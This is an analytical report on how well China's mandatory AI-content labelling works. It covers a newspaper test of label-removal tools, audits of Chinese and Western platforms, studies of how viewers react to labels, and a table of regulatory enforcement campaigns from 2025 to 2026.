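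The newspaper's reporters generated several sets of pictures of handmade jewellery and opened test accounts on a number of social platforms, posing as the owner of a craft brand. They did not declare that the pictures were AI-generated, but every platform flagged the originals within ten minutes. The reporters then ran the same pictures through cheap commercial tools that remove AI labels and uploaded them again, and none of the platforms flagged them.

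The first result supports the official reading of Article 9. If platforms treat video the same way, someone who lawfully obtains an unlabelled Jimeng clip and forgets to declare it will probably get a notice anyway. The second result shows that this protection fails against a person willing to spend a few yuan.

The test covered only still images, and the newspaper did not publish the number of pictures or name the platforms or the AI model, so the results don't provide a detection rate for images, let alone for Seedance clips. They also don't show how the platforms detected the originals. The article reports a notice that a picture "may" contain AI-generated content, which is weaker than the wording the rules prescribe when a platform finds the metadata record. The platforms may have recognised the pictures from their appearance, or they may have read the record and worded the notice cautiously.

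One of the treated pictures originally had a visible "AI-generated" mark, and the platforms missed that one too. It is unclear from the article whether the mark was still visible after treatment. If it was, the platforms missed a label that any viewer could have read.

Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that the tools were a low-level form of evasion and that a genuine digital watermark would survive them. Another expert pointed out that the national standard reserves space for protective data that would expose a forged metadata record. But both defences are voluntary, and the test suggests that viewers lose out as a result. A signature in the metadata would also be only a partial remedy, because it can expose a false record but cannot help a platform that receives no record.

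The reporters found dozens of listings for such tools on a second-hand trading site, most priced between 1 and 10 yuan, while Xinhua found custom services costing thousands of yuan. Some sellers disguise the tools as ordinary photo editors to avoid liability. The invented jewellery brand soon gained a few followers, and one person asked how to buy the earrings.

Evidence on video is less systematic, but it also includes labelling failures. *谁在为“专家”隐藏AI标识* (July 2026), a commentary on the finance site cnfol.com, described searches for phrases such as "expert recommendation" on several short-video platforms. The searches found many advertisements with smeared pictures, clumsy movements and lips that did not match the words, and none had an AI notice. A person could spot these faults at a glance, so either the platforms' software missed them or nobody acted on the result.

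China Youth Daily's *“虚拟专家”批量上线，谁在隐藏AI标识* (2026), a report on the same kind of advertisement, includes a screenshot of an export menu with an option to "hide AI label". The option could be lawful under Article 9. If it leaves the metadata in place, platforms that read the metadata should still show a notice with the advertisements. The searches therefore suggest a failure at some later stage, but they can't show whether the advertisers removed the metadata, lost it in editing or used a tool that never wrote it.

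Sina's *部分AI微短剧仍未标注AI* (2026) reports that most of the AI-generated micro-dramas a reporter browsed at random in September had a label, but some did not. It gives no count.

### Foreign clips and partly real footage

A clip can also reach viewers without a usable label even if nobody has bought a removal tool. The simplest case is a clip from a foreign model, which lacks the Chinese metadata record.

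The same mismatch affects Chinese clips abroad. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded a video and an image from Kling, Kuaishou's generator, to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the video to YouTube. Both files contained metadata identifying them as AI-generated, but only one of the seven uploads, the video on TikTok, received a label. Such metadata is of little use if the receiving platform does not check for it or cannot interpret it.

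Partly real footage poses a different problem for detectors, because most of the picture contains nothing AI-generated to detect. OCPL cites a test in which commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly generated images but only 55% on authentic images that AI had partly altered. Random guessing would score 50% if half the images in such a test were genuine.

Businesses increasingly make this kind of material. China National Radio's *AI探店视频法律边界亟待厘清* (2026), a November report on AI videos promoting restaurants, includes an interview with Zhao Ting, co-founder of a catering company that has tried three methods. The company first used AI to generate both the food and the premises, but stopped because customers could be misled and a platform's new rules prohibited it. In the second method, it uses real photographs to make a video with a digital presenter. In the third, a real presenter visits the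 restaurant and an editor adds AI elements and dubbing. Zhao said customers responded well to the third kind. These videos are also the hardest for a platform to classify and the least obviously in need of a label.

The restaurant videos that the radio reporter saw usually had an AI notice, unlike the reported videos of fake experts. Advertisers who expect customers to visit a real shop have less to lose from disclosing AI use than a seller who relies on a fake professor.

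### Xiaohongshu's policy and the differences between platforms

Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre in Gansu, told Xinhua that platforms apply different standards and have unequal detection abilities. A video labelled on one platform can therefore go undetected on another after a change of format. According to Xiong, Douyin has some internal teams that try to evade its detection and others that try to catch them. Smaller platforms may not be able to afford such teams.

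Xiaohongshu announced one of the clearest policies the day after Seedance 2.0 came out. When the platform detects AI content that the poster has not declared, it adds a label and limits how widely the post spreads, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). Xiaohongshu also threatened severe penalties for tutorials on removing labels.

The limit on distribution goes beyond the notice that the Labelling Measures require. It gives authors a commercial reason to declare AI content, since they keep normal distribution if they do and risk losing much of their audience if they hide it. In August 2026 another short-video platform, which Sina's *AI带货须亮明“身份”* (2026) does not name, introduced a similar rule for videos that sell goods and also required AI-generated material to match the real product.

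How well this incentive works depends on the chance of detection. Several studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that people engage less with content labelled as AI, so declaring it has a downside too. Suppose a label loses an author 10% of their views, and the platform cuts 80% of the views of any undeclared AI post it detects. Hiding the AI then brings more views on average whenever the chance of detection is below 12.5%. Most people who post untouched clips would do better to declare, if detection works as well as it did for the newspaper's original pictures, but the penalty gives little reason to declare to someone who has made detection unlikely.

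The policy also depends on the detection it is meant to support. OCPL describes unlabelled videos seen on Xiaohongshu in June, which had got past both the software and what the company called a "huge human reviewer group". Neither source gives the share of undeclared AI posts that the platform catches.

### How Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube compare

China's difficulties are easier to judge alongside the record of platforms elsewhere. In August and September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube had solved the same problems. Their audit had two main parts.

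For the upload test, the researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers posted these from empty accounts on 21 September, without declaring them as AI-generated, and checked for labels after 24 hours. They posted only the eight videos to YouTube.

| Platform | What creators must label under its policy | Test uploads labelled |
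|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic audio | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | No explicit requirement | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The total was 36 of 59, or 61%, even though 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable signs of AI. The platforms did about equally well with video (20 of 32) and still images (16 of 27). That makes it a little more plausible that the Chinese newspaper's results with untouched images also apply to video, though the two tests used different platforms and tools.

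Most of the original markers identifying the researchers' posts as AI-generated did not survive the upload. The platforms had generally stripped the metadata from the copies the researchers downloaded, though Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect the hidden signals from their own companies' models. TikTok was the only platform that consistently attached its own label to the downloaded copies. Chinese law requires every platform to keep such a label in the file, which should help when users move clips between services. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Chinese platforms do this.

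For the other part of the audit, the researchers collected 10,722 public posts by searching for 15 terms related to public risks, such as "flood" and "war", and five related to AI. They examined by hand a random sample of 500 posts, stratified by platform and type of search term. Among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered content that viewers could take as authentic. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, even if the sample was representative. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts had a platform label although the researchers saw no clear sign of AI in them.

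Labelling rates were higher for posts found through the AI-related searches. Similarly, restaurants in China often disclose their use of AI, while sellers who use fake professors do not. The fakes most likely to mislead people seem least likely to have a label.

Indicator, a publication on digital deception, also found inconsistent labelling when it posted more than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms in March 2026. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok a third and Instagram only 14%, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary. The September figures are higher for all three, but the two tests used different tools, and results can change quickly. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI in March. In September, YouTube missed the one OpenAI video in the test.

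By this standard, the gaps in China are not unusual. The Chinese platforms in the newspaper's test caught all the untouched files, compared with 61% for the four Western-market platforms. But the reporters may have used a Chinese model whose metadata the platforms could already read, whereas Rijsbosch and colleagues chose a wide range of tools. Their audit did not include treated copies, so it has no equivalent of the newspaper's second result.

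China's platforms also have a broader duty to label AI content than foreign ones. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 social platforms' policies, describes China as the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on every type of AI content. Its data date from spring 2025, before the European Union's transparency rules took effect in August 2026, but the European duty to disclose is still narrower and centres on deepfakes. A Chinese platform that labelled only realistic fakes could match the best foreign platform and still not comply with Chinese law.

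No systematic audit of Chinese platforms appears to exist. Gao and colleagues included only services available in English, and the other audits chose platforms used in Europe and North America. A Chinese version would be simple to design. Researchers could post AI-generated clips on Douyin, Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and WeChat without declaring them, then record the exact notice shown on each clip. The sample could include free and paid clips from Jimeng, along with clips from other Chinese generators and foreign models. Repeating the test after ordinary editing would show how often users remove the label without meaning to. The researchers would break the duty to declare AI content, which may be one reason nobody has published such a study.

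### What viewers make of a label

A label that reaches the viewer still has to change what the viewer believes. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment on this with 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page that resembled the BBC's website. About half, chosen at random, got a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

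Readers who saw the label rated the article as less accurate by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in the policy, but their support for it and their general concern about misinformation did not change measurably. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. If familiarity weakens the reaction, labels may have less effect on viewers who see them every day.

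The experiment put its label at the end of a news article, whereas the Chinese standard requires one at the start of a video, so we can't infer from it how a Douyin user would react to an AI-generated video of a flood. It does show that a label can lower trust without affecting what people think of the proposal, even when nothing in the article is false.

Research on other kinds of content is mixed. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content and resist misinformation. Other studies found that labels reduced belief in true claims, or made misleading AI content without a label more believable. The last effect is a particular problem when some AI content goes unlabelled. If Douyin labelled nine out of ten AI clips, its users might reasonably start to take a missing label as a sign that a clip was real, and so be more likely to believe the tenth.

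In a case from October 2026, AI-generated videos misled viewers despite being labelled. Short-video accounts invented a poor boy called Xiao Hai, who wept about his childhood and sold goods to sympathetic older viewers. At least one viewer travelled alone by train to visit him. *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (2026), a commentary in Workers' Daily, says the accounts had labelled the videos as AI-generated and some platforms had added a warning to judge them carefully. The commentator thought some viewers had missed the small text and others had not understood what "AI-generated" meant.

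A larger label might have helped the first group but not the second, and it would not have made the sales pitch honest. Ren Chao, a law professor in Shanghai, told China National Radio that the duty to label and the duty to be truthful are separate, so a business that correctly labels an invented restaurant visit can still be liable for false advertising.

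## Whether enforcement changed what companies and users do

Most of the unlabelled clips that reporters and researchers found on Chinese platforms broke existing rules, so whether the rules work depends partly on what happens to people and companies that ignore them. Between September 2025 and December 2026, Chinese regulators and police announced at least 16 relevant actions, with some totals in the millions. Only three were mainly about AI labels: one against a group of apps in November 2025, the February 2026 removals and the April decision against ByteDance's products.

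### The record since September 2025

The earliest penalties after the Labelling Measures took effect were for deception. In September 2025 Douyin banned accounts that used AI to impersonate the public figure Yu Donglai and sell goods, and regulators in Quanzhou fined a company, according to OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The next month the national market regulator publicised fines on two advertisers. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a law firm's bimonthly update, reports that one used AI to invent "inheritors" of an ancient ointment and the other imitated a famous presenter to claim that an ordinary food had healing effects.

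On 25 November 2025 the CAC acted against mobile apps for breaking the labelling rules. The next issue of Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that some generation services had exported files without a visible label, left out the metadata record or stored it in the wrong place. It also reports that some platforms had not checked for the record, shown a notice or given users a way to declare AI content. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* gives the penalties in its title. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) quotes the authorities' description of the targets as "a batch of" apps, without a number. The action came 11 weeks before the February removals, which Li had called the first major action disclosed since labels became mandatory. It also gave ByteDance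 five months' warning that inspectors were checking exported files.

Two long campaigns produced many of the figures for 2026. One concerned labels on short videos, including labels for fiction and marketing. Yicai Global (2026) reported that in March the CAC directed 12 large platforms to test their labelling tools. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) covers a month of removals by six platforms. The same day, the CAC announced its wider plan for standard tags, a compulsory step before posting and a phased review of older clips, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced plans to standardise short video content labelling*. In May the CAC extended the system to all platforms, and in July the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published the results of the next two months.

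The CAC opened the other drive, a four-month campaign against AI misuse, on 30 April. The first phase dealt mainly with AI products. The CAC's July notice lists unregistered models, weak safety filters, poisoned training data and poor labelling among its targets. The second phase dealt with content, such as false information and impersonation (Xinhua, *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026).

MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) reports a separate action against "self-media", accounts that publish their own news and commentary. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) links to a headline giving 39,000 accounts for the Spring Festival clean-up. OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* gives nearly 40,000, apparently for the same campaign.

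Police published two sets of cases, one in Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) and the other in Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). The latest large action came on 1 December, when the broadcasting regulator opened a campaign against low-quality micro-dramas. Landymore's *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year’s Worth of Microdramas* (2026) reports the removals announced with the campaign.

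| Announced | Target | Offence | Reported count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Douyin accounts and a company | AI impersonation of Yu Donglai | Over 1,000 accounts; fine of 150,000 yuan | OECD |
| 16 October 2025 | Two advertisers | False advertising with AI | Fines of 1.2 million and 200,000 yuan | Bird & Bird |
| 14 November 2025 | Accounts | AI impersonation of public figures to sell goods | 8,700 items; 11,000 accounts | Bird & Bird |
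| 25 November 2025 | Apps | Missing labels, metadata and platform checks | No number published | Bird & Bird |
| 12 February 2026 | Accounts and sellers of removal tools | Unlabelled AI content | 543,000 items; 13,421 accounts | TechNode |
| Early 2026 | Accounts | Low-quality AI content, misinformation and other offences | 708,000 posts; nearly 40,000 accounts | OECD |
| 21 March 2026 | Short videos on six platforms | Unlabelled AI, fiction or staged marketing | 37,000 videos; 3,400 accounts | MLex |
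| 28 April 2026 | Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng | Ineffective AI labelling | Three products; no published fine | China Daily |
| 3 May 2026 | Self-media accounts | Missing AI labels, missing sources or undisclosed fiction | 98,000 accounts | MLex |
| 12 May 2026 | Short videos since January | Staged scenes and other violations | 520,000 videos; 68,000 accounts | Yicai Global |
| 6 July 2026 | AI misuse campaign, phase one | Unregistered models, weak filters, poor labelling and others | 14,000 AI products; 6 million posts; 26,000 accounts | CAC notice |
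| 10 July 2026 | Short videos since May | Missing or wrong content labels | 241,000 videos; 21,000 accounts | Science and Technology Daily |
| 18 August 2026 | Individuals | Rumours about businesses | 14 cases, several involving AI | Xinhua |
| 2 September 2026 | AI misuse campaign, phase two | False, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors | 5.61 million posts; 49,000 accounts; 2,400 sites and apps | Xinhua |
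| 24 November 2026 | Individuals | AI-generated rumours | 10 cases | Global Times |
| 1 December 2026 | Micro-dramas and other videos | Vulgar or formulaic plots; unauthorised faces and voices | About 475,000 dramas; 42,000 videos | Landymore |

### Why the totals do not add up

Several of these totals overlap. The March removals fall within the period of the 12 May figures, so the CAC probably counted them twice. If Douyin removed a fake flood video in June, it could appear in the results of both long drives. The CAC has not published enough detail for outsiders to remove the duplicates.

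The figures for the two phases of the AI misuse campaign are the safest to add together, because one phase followed the other. The 5.61 million posts must be from the second phase alone, although English reports give them as the result of the whole campaign. The first phase had already dealt with 14,000 AI products, and a running total of products could not have fallen to 2,400. Together, the two phases covered about 11.6 million posts and 75,000 accounts.

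The offences differ even more than the dates. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, a machine-written summary, attributes the whole May total to missing AI labels. According to MLex, the regulator also cited accounts that gave no source for news or presented fiction as fact, and it announced penalties, which do not necessarily mean removal. The 520,000 short videos are an even poorer measure of AI enforcement, because China Daily's Chinese site describes them as "staged and other" violations (虚假摆拍等违规短视频), a category that includes scenes with human actors and no AI.

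In July, Science and Technology Daily listed cases in which people had posed as delivery riders carrying their children to work, acted out quarrels between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, and staged appeals for a seriously ill child. The accounts had left out the tag for fictional performance, and the newspaper does not mention AI in any of the cases.

The authorities also seem to have been counting different things. In February they removed about 40 items for each account they penalised. That ratio was about 230 in the first phase of the AI misuse campaign, eight in the short-video totals of 12 May and less than one in the impersonation cases of November 2025. A "post" may be a comment in one campaign and a video in another, and some campaigns may have closed accounts where others only deleted posts.

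The rise from 8,700 removed items in November 2025 to 5.61 million in September 2026 is therefore not a trend. Figures from the short-video drive allow a somewhat fairer comparison. If its count began on 1 January, platforms removed about 3,900 videos a day up to 12 May and about 4,100 a day over the next two months. The number of accounts penalised fell from roughly 515 a day to 355. Removals hardly changed even though the compulsory labelling step was introduced between the two periods. Users may have complied more while platforms searched harder for the remaining violations, or neither may have changed much. The definitions also changed, from staged video more generally in the May total to breaches of the labelling rules in the July total.

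The count of 475,000 micro-drama removals probably includes older titles or several copies of the same one. *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* (Chen, 2026) reports that 430,000 titles came out in the first eight months of 2026, more than 90% of them AI-generated. At that pace, about 590,000 would have come out by the end of November, and the removals would equal 80% of them. Regulators are unlikely to have taken down that much of a year's output and left a working industry. The removals also came before the new campaign, since *China Tightens Short Drama Rules, Removing Thousands of Videos* (Sixth Tone, 2026) describes them as the regulator's work over the year so far.

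### Who bore the penalties

| Penalised party | Main actions | Heaviest measure with published details |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders | Most of the actions in the record | Account closure; criminal measures by police |
| Advertisers | September and October 2025 | Fine of 1.2 million yuan |
| Distribution platforms | Apps in November 2025; smaller platforms in July 2026 | Removal from app stores |
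| Generation services | Apps in November 2025; ByteDance in April 2026; AI misuse campaign | Removal from app stores; a warning for ByteDance |
| Sellers of removal tools | February 2026; possibly phase one of the AI misuse campaign | Action against accounts and shops |

Account holders bore most of the penalties, and only they faced police action. A man surnamed Ma, who made a video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing, was placed under criminal compulsory measures, which range from bail to arrest. In one of the August cases, a man posted an AI-generated video of a car crash on Douyin. Police imposed administrative penalties in most of these cases, and one person faced criminal charges. None of the reports mentions a separate penalty for a missing label.

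The case of the Sichuan woman who published fake news from Doubao shows how unevenly responsibility can fall. Jiang reports that the woman, surnamed Dong, asked the chatbot for a recent story that was true and "based on verifiable evidence", though she also wanted a sensational headline. Doubao produced a false story about a knife attack, and Dong posted it on the news platform Toutiao. ByteDance owns both Doubao and Toutiao. Police punished Dong, who had earned 15 yuan from nearly a year of such posts, but Jiang mentions no penalty for ByteDance.

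Platforms and generation services faced action, but the authorities rarely gave details. In July the CAC told local regulators to summon some small and medium-sized platforms that had not enforced short-video labelling, but it didn't name them. The 14,000 AI products in the first phase of the AI misuse campaign include websites, apps and AI agents, and the notice doesn't separate labelling failures from unregistered models or weak filters. The only second-phase products given as examples in the CAC's September notice are AI agents with sexual content or other material harmful to minors.

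There is even less evidence about removal tools. The clearest sign of further action after the February cases is the delisting of more than 1,300 "illegal AI goods" in the first phase. That category could include label removers, but also face-swapping software or unregistered chatbots.

### Whether the state spared its AI industry

Regulators removed apps from stores over labelling before Seedance 2.0 was released to the public, and in April they publicly criticised three products of ByteDance, one of China's most important AI companies. The CAC printed those products' names in full, whereas its September notice partly masked the names of offending AI products with asterisks. These actions count against ChinaTalk's suggestion that Beijing tolerated unlabelled video for the sake of AI growth, which implies that regulators would avoid penalising AI companies.

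A narrower claim, that the state is gentler with its largest companies, has more support. Some of the unnamed apps were removed from app stores, while Jimeng, Jianying and Maoxiang received correction orders and warnings. The platforms summoned in July were small or medium-sized, and in September the CAC praised the operators of the biggest platforms and chatbots for cooperating. But large companies can also afford better detection and may have complied better, and the operators of the delisted apps may have refused to make changes. The CAC published too little about the individual cases to show which explanation is right.

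It is doubtful that the law allows a fine for a missing label alone, so the absence of published fines is not strong evidence of leniency. The advertisers who paid up to 1.2 million yuan had broken advertising rules, which apply whether or not a business uses AI. In the second phase of the AI misuse campaign, the CAC listed fines among the measures for product operators who refused to make corrections, but it gave no amount or example.

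ByteDance's April penalty also resembles those given to platforms over matters unrelated to AI. In September 2025 the CAC took action in three cases over trending lists, two of them for giving too much space to celebrity trivia. According to Bird & Bird, each platform was summoned, ordered to correct the problem and told to deal strictly with the staff responsible. ByteDance's penalty therefore looks like the standard response to a large platform's failings rather than a special concession to AI, though it also suggests that the CAC considered bad labelling about as serious as excessive celebrity coverage.

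The micro-drama campaign is further evidence against a general policy of protecting AI video. Xinhua's *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026) puts the sector's value above 100 billion yuan and its users above 850 million. The broadcasting regulator nevertheless gave platforms until the end of the year to stop offering cash rewards for watching, and threatened to suspend updates to programmes that broke the rules. If the state will place such restrictions on a business that now depends on AI video, it probably treats missing labels mildly more because labelling is a low priority than because it wants to shield AI.

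### Clips that flatter the state

The published cases show that accounts can be punished for false videos even when the message is wholesome. In July the CAC punished accounts for what it called fake "positive energy", the official term for uplifting content. One account had staged a Bentley driver rescuing stranded newlyweds, and another had staged a mountaineer saving a homeless woman. Both stories portray Chinese society favourably, but neither is about the government or a foreign rival.

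The CAC paid special attention to content about the armed forces. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) describes an account that invented a pregnant woman whose husband had died on a military mission and asked viewers to like and share the story. Other accounts showed people in uniform threatening to shoot, or mocked military figures. The CAC said such content misled the public and damaged the military's image. The widow's story could have aroused sympathy for soldiers, so the CAC was not targeting only hostile clips. Still, its stated concern for the military's image means that a clip's subject can affect how regulators treat it.

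None of the published cases concerns the clips that ChinaTalk described, such as overweight Americans on factory lines or American soldiers arresting Nicolás Maduro. Political favouritism is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven, because the CAC chooses only a few dozen examples from millions of items, mostly ones with a clear victim or a risk of panic in China. A fair test would compare equally realistic, unlabelled clips that differ only in whether they flatter or embarrass the government, and record which ones platforms label or remove.

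### How campaign enforcement works

The CAC enforces the rules largely through campaigns, each with a theme, a list of problems and a period of weeks or months. Provincial and city regulators pass the work on to the companies in their area, which inspect themselves, remove content and publish notices about it. The CAC then collects the totals, announces typical cases and often begins another phase. Wang's *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* links China's approach to platform responsibility to its authoritarian political system and its domestic platforms.

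Local offices have considerable freedom in how they carry out a campaign. In the AI misuse campaign, Jiangsu opened a channel for reporting five kinds of offence, including missing AI labels. Zhejiang gave major platforms individual compliance advice, and Shanghai issued a guide to help the public recognise AI risks. Huawei added a special check of registration and labelling to its app store. The CAC did not specify whether this check includes testing the app's output. If it does, it goes further than the paperwork review in Article 7.

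The main advantage of campaigns is speed. The micro-drama campaign opened on a Tuesday, and by Thursday people were complaining that series had vanished from Hongguo, ByteDance's micro-drama app, according to Global Times' *China's new regulation keeps micro-drama boom going, not fizzling out* (2026). Most of the platforms that CCTV tested had the compulsory step for short videos within about a month of the order. A lawsuit or a formal investigation of each platform would have taken far longer. Campaigns also take few state resources, because companies do most of the searching, and the CAC can change the target between phases as new abuses appear.

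Publicizing penalties extends their effect beyond the people punished. Platforms issued 54 notices during the first months of the short-video drive and 46 during the second phase of the AI misuse campaign. A seller who reads that Douyin has closed accounts for using a celebrity's face may decide not to try it. The Global Times, a state newspaper, argues that such intervention also helps business by preventing a flood of cheap, repetitive dramas from tiring audiences.

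However, pressure to show results quickly gives companies a reason to delete doubtful material, and the published totals include wrongful deletions as well as correct ones. None of the announcements gives the number of appeals or mistaken removals, or estimates how many violations the platforms missed. The CAC can therefore report a successful campaign without knowing whether viewers now see fewer unlabelled clips.

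Enforcement pressure also tends to fade between campaigns, as Irene Zhang observed after companies' initial rush to comply in September 2025. AI impersonation of public figures kept recurring, with cases in September and November 2025 and in February and September 2026. Four rounds of penalties in a year did not end it, though better tools and rising output would have made it harder to stop under any system.

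### Evidence of changed behaviour

Platforms added or corrected labels on short videos more than 1.275 million times in about two months, according to the July announcement, or around five times for every video removed. This is the best evidence that platforms changed, because it shows them using the remedy that the labelling rules prescribe instead of relying mainly on deletion. The figure covers all six descriptions, so nobody can tell how many of the new labels were for AI. It also includes older clips that platforms reviewed, and a label added by a platform is not evidence that the uploader's habits have changed.

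The corrections also equal only about one in every 6,000 videos uploaded in that period, based on OCPL's estimate of 130 million a day. Either nearly everyone was labelling correctly or the platforms found only a small share of the violations. The fake-expert advertisements that journalists found in July, the month of the announcement, make the second explanation more likely.

Besides introducing the compulsory step, platforms have expanded their databases of faces, voices and known violations, according to the CAC. Some of these changes came soon after an official order, but nobody has published a before-and-after measurement of how often AI videos carry the right label. Researchers could have made one by taking comparable samples in April and July.

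For users, the evidence is mostly individual cases, and police naturally publicise violations rather than compliance. One August case suggests that some people have learned to exploit doubts about AI by dismissing real footage as fake. A man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated, and police treated the claim as a harmful rumour. Dong's case suggests that official messages don't get through to everyone. She had been posting for nearly a year when police found her in June 2026, after months of campaigns and publicity. According to police, she still believed that what the chatbot wrote was true and that nobody would punish her for publishing it.
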